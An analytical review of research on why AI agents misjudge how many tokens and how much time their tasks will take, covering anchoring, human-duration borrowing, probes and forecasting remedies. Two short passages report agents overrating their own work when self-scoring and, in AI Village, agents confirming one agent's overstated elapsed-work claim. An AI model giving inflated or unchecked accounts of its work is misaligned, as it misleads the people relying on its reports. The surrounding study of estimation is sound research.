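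Skew and optimism can also be hard to separate in one person's estimate. Jørgensen's *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions* suggests that developers asked for the most likely effort may unconsciously assume ideal conditions. Their answer would then be lower than the true most likely value, and skew would explain only part of the shortfall.

Researchers could test whether a model's estimates account for the occasional runs that use far more tokens than usual. They could ask it for the most likely token count, the median and the mean, and for the chance that the run will exceed each. At a spread of 0.7, estimates that account for these long runs should put the chance of exceeding the most likely count at about 76%. If the estimates leave out setbacks, that chance would be much lower and the three counts would be close together.

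The evidence suggests that models don't know the tail well, since the 90% ranges that Ouyang and colleagues collected before the task were far too narrow. The same prompt asked for a median, which about half of the runs should have exceeded. If clearly more than half did, a preference for the most likely value could not explain the underestimates, but the researchers don't report that share.

The size of the shortfall also limits this account. If estimates were typically a quarter of actual use, the spread would have to be about 1.2 for the most likely value to be that low, and a third of runs would then use less than 0.3 times or more than 3.3 times the median number of tokens. Agents may be that uncertain about long tasks, but this is hard to check without a published ratio of estimated to actual use.

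This explanation fits forecasts of running time less well. *Time Predictions* describes nearly all distributions of time use as skewed towards long times, so a model that usually named the most likely value should guess too few minutes as well as too few tokens. But most of the time forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected were too high. Naming the mean instead could make most forecasts too high, but it would not make them three times too long, as GPT-5.6 Sol's were.

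## The case that models borrow their numbers from what they have read

A model usually has no record of how its own past runs went, so it may forecast with the kind of numbers people have written for similar work. Its time forecasts would then be too long, because text about software mostly describes how long people take. Its token estimates would be too low if most text about tokens describes short chats.

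One habit could then explain both errors, although they go in opposite directions. Direct evidence supports this explanation for time estimates, but for token estimates it is a conjecture that none of the token studies tested.

The blog post *coding agents sense of time* argues that models take their time estimates from human writing. Sprint plans, design documents and posts about features that took two weeks describe people at work, so a model that learned from them will estimate how long a person would take and then finish at machine speed. In one example, Anthropic's Claude Code estimated 6 to 8 hours for a phase of a project and finished it in about 10 minutes. The post adds that a model has no clock. It processes tokens in order, but their order doesn't show how many seconds have passed, so the model can't learn its own speed just by working.

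### Tasks that take seconds

In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 short tasks, then timed them. The tasks included writing a haiku, fixing a bug and summarising a document. Each needed a single reply, which took 1 to 90 seconds.

| Model | Median forecast ÷ actual | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
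| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

Only the two OpenAI models overshot by the four to seven times reported in the paper's abstract. Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, two small open models that Garikaparthi ran on local hardware, typically guessed too low.

Even if all four models had borrowed human durations, they would not necessarily all guess too high, because the direction of the error also depends on how fast each model runs. Garikaparthi mentions tasks that took GPT-4o about 8 seconds and OLMo3-7B about 27. A forecast of 20 seconds would be 2.5 times the actual time for GPT-4o and about a quarter too short for OLMo3-7B. Neither model can infer from the prompt what hardware it is running on.

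OLMo3-7B's forecasts also varied too little with difficulty. On average, they were 1.79 times the true duration for easy tasks but only 0.39 times for very hard ones.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. In 11 of the 26 pairs, the task labelled harder finished sooner. This can happen when the harder task has a short, structured answer and the easier one leads to a long reply. FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while swapping two variables, which is even simpler, took 20.3.

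GPT-5 got only 2 of these 11 pairs right (18%), while the other three models scored between 45% and 55%, about as well as guessing. GPT-5's score suggests that it judged by how hard each task looked, but this is weak evidence on its own. A model that guessed at random would score as badly about 3% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four such models would do so is about 12%. The times in three of the pairs also differed by less than 5%.

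A further test varied how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. Its median forecast was 7.8 times too long at the minimal setting and 3.8 times too long at the high setting. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to longer runs, which came closer to the human-scale forecasts.

Qwen3-8B fits this account less well. With its reasoning mode on, it generated three to five times as many output tokens. If its forecasts had stayed the same, its ratio should have fallen from 0.78 to between 0.16 and 0.26, but it fell only to 0.59. Its forecasts probably rose too, which suggests that the model adjusted them for some of the extra output.

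GPT-5 and GPT-4o also attempted six longer tasks with tools. For a data-analysis task, both forecast about four minutes. GPT-5 finished in 41 seconds, so its forecast was about six times the actual time. GPT-4o ran for 616 seconds, so its forecast was less than half the actual time. Four of GPT-4o's six runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, probably because they reached a time limit, and its forecasts were too low for three of those four.

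### Tasks that take minutes or hours

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested longer work in October 2026. Their AgentTime suite contains 222 tasks from 18 existing test sets, ranging from answering multiple-choice science questions to reproducing a research paper. They tested whether agents could forecast how long a task would take, estimate afterwards how long it had taken, and work for a requested length of time.

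Each agent read a task description and forecast how many minutes it would need to do the task. It then did the task in a separate session with no time limit, measured by a timer it could not access. In the table, the typical miss is the factor by which forecasts were too high or too low.

| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median running time | Typical ratio | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
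| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 6 minutes | 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 13 minutes | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |

All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, so Sol's forecasts were the most inflated largely because it finished soonest. One would expect this if the models had learned similar durations from similar text and none had learned its own speed.

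The exponents show that the models forecast longer times for longer tasks rather than repeating one number. When a task took ten times as long, Sol and Fable 5.1 forecast about 8 times as long, and Astra forecast 13 times as long. If the models borrowed their numbers from what they had read, they must also have learned from it which tasks tend to take longer.

An agent's forecast could also be too long because the agent stops early. It might correctly predict that a proper job will take an hour, then do a poor one in ten minutes and overrate the result. Some agents did overrate their work when they scored it themselves. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a 2026 blog post about an earlier version of the project, found that even in runs that scored at least 95%, Fable 5's forecasts were 3.1 times too long and Sol's were 9.9 times too long, so stopping early is unlikely to be the main cause.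 This check is imperfect because successful runs probably include more of the short tasks, for which the forecasts were worst.

### Ninety minutes for almost everything

Forecasts were much flatter when all the tasks were of one kind. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's preliminary study used only the program-rebuilding tasks, which come from the ProgramBench test set.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both tended to guess around an hour and a half, and their forecasts changed little with the actual length of the run (compression exponents of 0.24 and 0.19). Opus's runs often took about that long, but GPT-5.5's were much shorter, so 64% of Opus's forecasts came within a factor of 1.5 of the true time, compared with 1% of GPT-5.5's. On runs that took Opus less than 25 minutes, its forecasts were as inflated as GPT-5.5's for the same tasks.

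The greater variety of tasks in the main study could alone account for much of the difference, although that study also used newer models, which may have improved. A model can expect a multiple-choice question to take less time than a programming project without knowing its own speed, but it needs more detailed knowledge to tell which of two programming projects will take longer. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude from the preliminary study that the agents knew roughly how long such tasks usually take but not how long a particular run would take them.

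In a second ProgramBench study, more information about the task didn't make either Opus 5 or Sol consistently more accurate. The models forecast first from the task description alone, then with the documentation as well, and then with the program itself and tools to explore it, and Sol's forecasts became longer. If the models had mainly lacked information about the task, their errors should have shrunk, so the result makes more sense if they lacked information about their own speed.

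*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* also reports that Sol's time forecasts were broadly the same whether the program running it was Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, even though it took about 2.5 times as many rounds in Claude Code. A model that overlooks this difference when forecasting minutes could also overlook it when forecasting tokens, which increase with the number of rounds because more text is resent.

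### Forecasts for "you" and for a skilled human

If models simply repeat human completion times, they should forecast the same time for themselves as for a person. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this in 4,100 sessions with Fable 5 and Sol. They asked how long a task would take either "you", a frontier AI agent, or a skilled human professional.

Fable forecast about four times as long for a human as for itself, and Sol forecast about three times as long. Small changes in wording, such as "finish" for "complete", moved the forecasts by only about 10%. Both models also expected to be slightly faster than a frontier AI agent. So if the models borrow human durations, they must adjust them rather than just copy them.

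The adjustment seems to be too small. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that, on the earlier version of the test suite, Sol's forecasts for itself were about 7 times its actual running time. If Sol's forecast for a human was three times its forecast for itself, the human forecast was about 21 times Sol's actual running time. Sol needed to divide the human forecast by 21, but it divided by only 3. Fable's forecasts for itself were about 3 times too long, and it divided by 4 when it needed to divide by 12. These are rough averages, and the two measurements may not cover exactly the same tasks.

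The adjustment also varied with task length. On short tasks, neither model forecast that it would be faster than a person, while on longer ones, both forecast that they would be about ten times faster. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human. The forecasts were most inflated on short tasks and came close to the true times only for runs of several hours. So the error was largest where the models made no allowance for being faster than people. This is the best evidence in these studies, though still indirect, that the forecasts start from human durations.

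The models' explanations are less clear evidence of a human source. When forecasting for a person, the models sometimes named the programmer who had written the original software, but when forecasting for themselves, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being an AI. They could still have attached human durations to those steps, but the explanations don't show where the minutes came from.

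Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest that models could learn typical tool durations from timestamps in their training data, or rely on assumptions about how fast they generate text, but they say their experiments can't distinguish between the two.

### Numbers in plain view

Models rely heavily on any times they can read. After 23 of the AgentTime tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its run had taken. When Sol could see the timestamps in its record, its answers were typically wrong by a factor of 1.07. Without timestamps and other time cues, the models could still see what they had done but could not reliably convert it into minutes. Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable 5.1 and Astra were off by a factor of about 2.6.

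Models also pick up numbers from each other. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* analyses records from AI Village, a project where several agents work together on computer tasks. After an agent saw another's estimate of elapsed time, its own estimate typically fell within 2 minutes of that number, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent claimed more than 80 minutes of work when the true figure was 74. A second agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

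Something similar happens with word counts. *LIFEBench* (2025), a test of whether models write to a requested length, had models report how many words they had just written. Although the finished text was in their context, the counts they reported were consistently closer to the requested length than the actual counts were.

These cases show models borrowing from text in the prompt or the conversation. This makes it more plausible that models also borrow from training text, but doesn't demonstrate it, because nobody can trace a forecast of ninety minutes to a particular sentence in the training data.

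### Do low token estimates come from text about chats?

A 300-word chat reply is about 400 tokens, while the bug fixes in the study by Bai and colleagues averaged more than 1.5 million tokens for some models. If most of the token counts in a model's training text came from chats, the model might predict that a large job would take a few tens of thousands of tokens.

The idea that models borrow their numbers from what they have read is conjecture. None of the token studies examined what the training text says about token use or asked models where their figures came from. Borrowing would also be hard to distinguish from a failure to count re-sent text, since an estimate based on a typical chat and one that counts each piece of text only once could both be far too low for a long run.

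Some evidence suggests that models' estimates of length don't use the best information available inside the models. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small networks, called probes, to predict the length of a reply from the internal values a model computes while processing the prompt, before it has written any of the reply. For four chat models, the probes' predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. When the researchers asked the models directly for a prediction, most did only slightly better than chance.

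*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) found that even a simple linear probe of a model's internal values could estimate how many tokens remained in its reply. When the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it was about to reconsider, the probe's estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. At other points, the estimate fell by an average of 0.7 tokens. The internal values therefore reflected the extra work ahead.

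The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers trained the probes on the true lengths of many replies, while the models had no such feedback. Both studies also concern single replies. The length of an agent's run depends on files and test results that aren't yet in the model's context, so no probe could fully predict it.

Two findings count against a simple version of the conjecture. On software problems, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's estimates missed by about a third of mean token use, whereas chat-sized estimates would have missed by nearly all of it. In *BAGEN*, the agents could see how many tokens they had used so far in the run, so they did not need a number from a chat, yet they still guessed low more often than high. Borrowed counts might still affect estimates made before work starts, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

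### Do the opposite errors rule out optimism?

GPT-5 mostly underestimated tokens in the study by Bai and colleagues, but its time forecasts were about six times too long on Garikaparthi's short tasks and at least as inflated on the six tasks with tools. If models were generally optimistic, GPT-5 should have underestimated time as well. The two studies did use different tasks.

This is good evidence against a general tendency to give low estimates for every resource a task needs. It is much weaker evidence against optimism about the work itself, because a forecast of minutes combines the number of steps with the time each step takes, so a model can underestimate the steps and still overestimate the total time.

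Suppose a model plans 20 steps at 3 minutes each but takes 40 steps at 0.3 minutes each. The table also shows its input tokens if it counts resent text correctly, assuming an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more tokens per step.

| | Forecast | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Minutes per step | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Total minutes | 60 | 12 | 5 |
| Input tokens | 580,000 | 1,960,000 | 0.30 |

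The model optimistically predicts half as many steps as it needs. But it also overestimates the time per step tenfold, so its time forecast is five times too long. Its token estimate for the same plan is less than a third of the true figure. Token use doesn't depend on how fast the model runs, so the error about speed doesn't offset the missing steps.

An error of this size about speed is plausible. In some of the AgentTime runs, Fable 5.1 generated about 80 tokens, or roughly 60 words, per second, which is about sixty times as fast as a person typing 60 words per minute. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that more than 80% of the time in its ProgramBench runs went to reasoning and generating text rather than waiting for tools, so generation speed largely determines how long a step takes. The post also reports that agents tend to underestimate this speed, but gives no figures.

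Much smaller errors about speed could hide optimism in the AgentTime results. Sol's forecasts were about three times too long. If Sol had expected half the true number of steps, it would have had to overestimate the time per step by a factor of about six. For Fable 5.1 and Astra, the overestimate would have to be less than a factor of three.

But the example shows only that optimism is possible. A model that correctly expected 40 steps at 1.5 minutes each would also forecast 60 minutes, as would a pessimistic one that expected 80 steps at 45 seconds each. To distinguish between these models, researchers would have to ask for forecasts of steps, tokens and minutes before the same runs, and none of these studies did.

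Ouyang and colleagues came closest, since they had agents estimate model calls as well as tokens, but not minutes. Garikaparthi and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked only for time. *BAGEN* included weeks in its warehouse simulation, but the simulation sets the length of a week, so a model's own speed doesn't affect the answer.

Until someone collects all three, it is hard to judge a remedy proposed in *coding agents sense of time*. The post advises developers to ask for files changed, tool calls or tokens instead of hours, so that human durations can't affect the answer. That would avoid forecasts of weeks for work that takes minutes. But the evidence from Bai and colleagues suggests that a developer who switched from hours to tokens could get an underestimate instead of an overestimate. A forecast of tool calls might be more useful, but only if models can predict how many steps they will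 take.

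## What examples, past results and training do to the estimates

The four explanations for low token estimates suggest different remedies. If agents expect too few setbacks, a record of their own failures should raise their estimates. If they don't account for the program resending the history on every call, an explanation or a correctly worked example should fix much of the error. If they take small numbers from text about chats, a realistic token count in the prompt should raise their estimates sharply. If they mainly lack information about the task, none of these remedies will make them much better at telling which tasks will use more tokens.

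Researchers have tried versions of several of these remedies, but usually for other purposes, so the results only partly separate the explanations.

### Estimates without the worked example

Bai and colleagues removed the worked example from their prompt to test whether the example, which gave a figure of 1.25 million input tokens, had caused the low estimates. Most models then stopped following the instruction to give an estimate, which left only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both underestimated by even more than before, especially for input tokens.

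Their estimates also tracked actual token use less closely without the example. GPT-5.2's correlations with actual use were 0.18 for input and 0.21 for output, and Sonnet 4.5's were 0.14 and 0.12. Sonnet 4.5's output correlation was 0.39 with the example, so the share of the variation in actual output that its estimates could account for fell from about 15% to below 2%.

Only these two models could do the task without a demonstration. The other six may have depended on the example more, but there is no way to tell from these runs.

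### Is the example an anchor?

An anchor is a number that pulls later estimates towards itself, whether or not it is relevant. Bai and colleagues conclude that anchoring on the example doesn't cause the low estimates, because the estimates were even lower without the example. They are right that the example didn't create the shortfall, but it could still have been an anchor if its number was higher than the models would otherwise have guessed but lower than the number of tokens they used.

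Suppose a fix takes 2.5 million input tokens and an agent would guess 250,000 on its own. If the example pulls that guess halfway towards 1.25 million, the agent answers 750,000, which is three times its original guess but only 30% of the true figure. Without the example, the estimate drops back to 250,000 and the shortfall grows, as it did in the experiment.

This is plausible for Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, because both averaged more than 1.5 million tokens per problem. It is less clear for GPT-5.2, which used fewer. If its average was below 1.25 million, the example would have raised most of its estimates without keeping them too low.

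An anchor would also make the estimates more alike. If every estimate moves halfway toward the anchor, the distance between any two estimates halves, so the example may partly explain the narrow range of input estimates in the main experiment.

Models do respond to anchors in other settings. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) asked 20 models to play a manager allocating a resource such as a marketing budget. In one version, the prompt first asked whether the manager intended to allocate more than an arbitrary percentage, such as 87%. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no effect, the average anchoring score was 0.39, and 19 of the 20 models scored above zero. These models are all from 2024, and an arbitrary percentage is not much like a realistic worked example, which an agent has good reason to give some weight.

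Anchoring can't easily explain why the example improved the correlations, though. A constant pull of one half turns every estimate F into

0.5 × F + 625,000

and multiplying by a positive number or adding a constant leaves a correlation unchanged. The example must therefore have done something else as well. It probably taught the agents something about method. The agent in the example runs seven commands before it answers. It lists the files, searches for every use of the faulty function, reads some of the code and runs the tests. Then it gives a figure for each phase of the work. A model that copied this procedure would learn more about the task before estimating.

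Another possibility is that the pull wasn't constant. If the example mainly made extreme guesses less extreme, it could have raised the correlation without teaching any method. Examples don't always help. Dong and colleagues showed four base models (models not trained as chat assistants) several sample answers with their token counts, but the models' predictions of their own answer lengths still had almost no correlation with the actual lengths.

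Researchers could separate these effects by keeping the example's steps and changing its token counts. The table shows what should happen if they quadrupled every count.

| Strength of the pull | Change in the estimates |
|---|---|
| None | Unchanged |
| Halfway, on a logarithmic scale | Twice as large |
| Complete | Four times as large |

Researchers could also keep the example's steps and remove all its numbers. If the correlations stayed as high as with the full example, they would come from the method rather than the numbers. Another test could use a real run from the agent's own logs, because the invented example seems to leave re-sent text out of its last phases. If a correct example removed most of the shortfall for input tokens but not for output tokens, that would be good evidence that models overlook re-sent text.

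### What models do with their own results

A record of the agent's own past runs should be more useful than one invented example. In the closest experiment, which concerns success rather than tokens, Barkan and colleagues offered models paid tasks with a penalty for failure.

Each model received nine offers in a row, each to solve a short Python task. It could decline the task, or accept it and gain $1 for solving it or lose $1 for failing. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. The prompt included all the earlier offers, the model's solutions and whether they had worked. The researchers ran 512 such sequences.

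By the ninth offer, every model still expected to solve more than half of the tasks. GPT-4.1's average confidence hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat. An earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* says that most models reduced their overconfidence "only slightly". The later paper is a little more positive, saying that some models reduced it while others didn't.

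After a few failures, Sonnet 3.5 made much better decisions, mainly because it became more cautious. By the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the tasks. It was no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and its stated confidence fell much less than its willingness to accept tasks.

A small drop in confidence isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a model expects to solve 80% of tasks, and holds this belief as firmly as if it had already solved eight out of ten similar tasks. If it then solves four tasks and fails four, its combined record is 12 out of 18, or 67%, which is still well above half even though it takes full account of the failures. GPT-4.1's confidence barely changed, which is harder to defend unless its initial belief deserved to be much firmer.

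Models might learn more easily from past token counts than from past failures, because a failure shows only that the model was too confident, while a token count also shows the size of the error. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's agents were very accurate about elapsed time when they could read the timestamps, so models can use relevant numbers when they have them. Forecasting a new task from such numbers is harder, because the agent has to judge how similar the new task is to past ones.

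### Updating during a run

In *BAGEN*, agents had a record of their token use only for the current run. They revised their estimates during the run, but the revisions did not always improve them.

The researchers scored how well each model could tell runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. They calculated the score once from the first estimate in each run and once from all the estimates. In the three environments with token budgets, using all the estimates gave a higher score in nine of the 15 model-environment pairs and a lower one in six. Gemini's score rose by 21.9 percentage points on Sokoban, for example, while Qwen's fell by 12.5 on the software problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because long runs contribute more estimates to the score that uses all of them.

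In the Warehouse simulation, all five models improved by 20 to 32 points. Opus and Sonnet started from 33.3%, the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

*BAGEN* also compared the models' Warehouse estimates with a simple rule that assumes the remaining rounds will use as much, on average, as the finished ones. The models predicted storage space better than the rule did, especially early in a run, but for money the rule was often about as good.

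That rule works in Warehouse partly because the number of rounds is fixed and known. It would underestimate the input tokens of a bug fix even if the agent knew how many rounds were left, because each call sends more text than the last. In the thirty-round example from the section on re-sent text, the first ten rounds use 190,000 input tokens, or 19,000 per round. The rule would predict 380,000 for the remaining twenty, but they use 980,000. An agent could therefore look carefully at its own record and still guess much too low. Re-sent text can't explain the low estimates in *BAGEN*, which counted each piece of text only once.

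### A prompt test of the planning fallacy

Malberg and colleagues tested directly for the planning fallacy, one of 30 biases they covered. The model again plays a manager, who has to estimate what percentage of the available time a project will need. One version of the prompt gives no history, and the other adds that similar projects have overrun by a stated percentage. If the model doesn't raise its estimate enough when given the history, they count this as the planning fallacy.

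For instance, a manager who would allocate 50% of the time might learn that similar projects took 40% longer than planned. To fully account for the overrun, the manager would have to raise the estimate to 70% rather than keep it at 50% or raise it only to 60%.

The researchers ran 1,000 such tests on each of the 20 models. They report evidence of each of the 30 biases in at least some models, but the planning fallacy was among the weaker ones, ranking 26th by average score.

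The test is a reasonable check on one part of the definition, whether a forecaster keeps to an optimistic plan despite a known history of delay. It is much weaker evidence of how models forecast their own work, because the project is imaginary, the model doesn't carry it out, and there is no actual completion time to compare with the estimate. In the experiments by Buehler and colleagues, students often failed to connect past delays to the task in front of them. Here the prompt largely makes that connection for the model by putting the history right next to the question. A model could do well on this test and still ignore its own past overruns when nobody mentions them.

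A closer test would give an agent a real record of its own estimates and actual token counts, then ask it to estimate the tokens needed for a new task of the same kind. The test should also include records in which the past estimates were too high. If the agent corrects its estimates in both directions, it is using the record. If it lowers them after overestimates but doesn't raise them after underestimates, it is being optimistic.

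### Training a model to estimate

Training can give a model far more experience than fits in a prompt. *BAGEN* trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to estimate the remaining tokens in simple Sokoban puzzles. The model first learned from 794 cases with the correct answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then gave its own answers and was rewarded for good ones (reinforcement learning).

The first stage raised the model's accuracy at judging whether a run could still succeed from 25.5% to about 90%. This gain probably overstates how much the model's judgement improved. Half the test cases were possible and half were impossible, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and a starting score so far below that suggests the model had trouble with the form of the answer. The researchers similarly say that the model already had the ability and needed to learn the right format.

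Token estimates improved less. Before training, 10.5% of the model's intervals contained the true amount. After both stages of training, 47% did, and the midpoint of the interval was typically off by 28%. Training the model to give wider intervals easily raises the percentage that contain the true amount. It exceeded 90% when the correct answers in the training data extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true amount, but such an interval can be 2,000 tokens wide in a task with a budget of 2,500.

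Reinforcement learning didn't work without the first stage. The model either answered "impossible" to everything or gave answers in an invalid format.

The researchers then trained other models and tried other tasks. The first four rows of the table show models tested on the task they were trained on, and the last three show models tested on a different task.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Correct about success | Intervals containing the true amount |
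|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | Search-R1 | 56.2% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sokoban | Sokoban | 78.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | Sokoban | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SWE-bench | SWE-bench | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Sokoban | Search-R1 | 40.8% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sokoban | Search-R1 | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | Sokoban | 50.0% | 0.0% |

*BAGEN* reports that models kept 17% to 36% of their reward when they moved to a new task. Even these figures probably overstate how much the models had learned about tokens. A model earned 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible" and up to 1.8 for a narrow interval that contained the true amount. Two of the three models that changed tasks gave no successful intervals, so all their reward must have come from answering "impossible".

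The poor transfer is some evidence against the idea that the models underestimate because of a general optimism that training could remove. If that optimism were the main problem, correcting it on one task should have improved the estimates on another. Instead, the models seem to have learned roughly how many tokens one kind of task takes, as one would expect if they had lacked a record of such tasks. The evidence is limited because all of these models are small and several never learned to give good intervals. A larger model might learn something more general.

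### Length signals inside the model

A model may also have information that it doesn't use in its stated estimate. The probes described in the previous section predicted the length of a reply much better than the models did.

The amount of this hidden information depends on what it is compared with. Merzouk and colleagues tested several ways to predict the length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school mathematics problems before the model began writing.

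| Method | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Always guess the median length | 58.7 |
| Use the length and wording of the prompt | 50.5 |
| Use a probe of the model's internal values | 42.3 |

The wording of the prompt alone was therefore enough to get about half of the probe's advantage over a constant guess. The researchers also generated ten answers to each problem, and their lengths varied so much that any method using only the prompt would miss by roughly 35 tokens on average. This means the probe was already fairly close to the best such a method could do.

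A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Merzouk and colleagues pushed the model's internal values along the direction the probe had found. The average answer length changed from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283, depending on which way they pushed, so these values can influence length. But the researchers didn't test random directions for comparison, and they don't claim that the model normally uses this signal. They also warn that the jump in their probe's estimate at the word "Wait" might be a reaction to the word itself rather than to the extra work ahead.

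Training may strengthen such signals. *LARFT* (2026) trained models to write to a requested length. Afterwards, the length of a reply was easier to predict from the model's internal values at the first token. The study also found signs that a model's early layers track the length of the current text. If that holds for agents, a model that overlooks re-sent text may still carry a rough internal measure of its context's length.

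It is doubtful how much of this applies to a whole agent run. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that probes did worse on longer outputs and had particular difficulty with tasks that required knowledge from outside the model. A bug fix involves both long outputs and outside knowledge. Probes also had trouble with new material. The probe that Merzouk and colleagues trained on school mathematics did worse than a constant guess on three of the four other datasets they tried with the same model.

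Researchers could check this with one of the open models from the token study, such as Qwen3-Coder. They could let the agent inspect the code, then train a probe to predict the total tokens from the agent's internal values at that point. If the probe did much better than the agent's own estimate, the agent would have useful information that its estimate didn't reflect. If both did badly, the weak correlations would mostly be due to a lack of information.

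### Breaking the task into steps

Psychologists have tried to correct people's estimates too, and two of their methods could work for agents. One is to unpack a task by listing its parts before estimating. Kruger and Evans found in 2004 that people who did this gave longer and less biased predictions, and that unpacking helped more when a task had many parts.

Bai and colleagues' prompt already asked for a breakdown by phase, and the estimates were still too low. The researchers don't report any runs without the breakdown, so the estimates might have been even lower without it.

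Unpacking, at least in this form, may help agents less than it helps people. People list the parts of their own task, which can remind them of work they had forgotten, but the prompt gives every agent the same general phases. An agent can fill in a number for "debugging" without thinking of anything that might go wrong. The list may also lead the agent to count only the new text in each phase, or to add up the most likely token counts, which usually gives too low a total.

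Researchers could compare this breakdown with the more specific lists suggested earlier and with a prompt that asks only for the total. Listing possible setbacks should help most if the underestimates come mainly from optimism, while listing rounds and tokens per round should help most if they come mainly from overlooking re-sent text.

### Reference class forecasting

The other method formalizes the outside view. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their costs, and decides where the new project belongs in it.

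One of its first uses was in a 2004 review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners expected the line to cost £320 million, including a margin of £64 million. The reviewers used similar projects to estimate that it would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. They said even these figures were probably too low, because the project was at such an early stage. The line eventually cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The outside view had raised the forecast, but not nearly enough.

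For agents, this kind of record is easy to collect, since providers already count every token. The record should come from the same model running in the same program, because different models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same bug. Deciding which past tasks are similar is harder. The group of all past bug fixes may be too broad, while the group of fixes to the same file may contain only two or three runs.

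The agent's own estimate is still useful for comparing tasks. In their 1977 report, Kahneman and Tversky suggest starting from the average of the group and moving only part of the way towards the forecaster's own judgement:

forecast = group average + r × (own estimate − group average)

Here r is the correlation between past estimates and results. Suppose an agent's past fixes averaged 2 million input tokens and its estimates averaged 500,000. It now estimates 750,000 for a new fix, which is 1.5 times its usual figure. If its estimates vary as much in proportion as actual use does, this corresponds to 3 million tokens. With a correlation of 0.38, the forecast is

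2,000,000 + 0.38 × (3,000,000 − 2,000,000) = 2,380,000

The record sets the general level, and the agent's estimate adjusts it modestly. This would remove most of the average shortfall but leave large errors on individual tasks, because a correlation of 0.38 is weak.

On the software problems in *TokenCast*, the agents' own estimates were more accurate than the median of past runs, so past results alone aren't always the better predictor, and combining the two might work better than using either alone.

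Past token counts already include the tokens spent on failed tests and re-sent text, so adjusting an agent's estimates to match them would correct the average error whatever its cause. That is enough for someone who only wants to predict a bill, but it wouldn't show why the agent guesses low.
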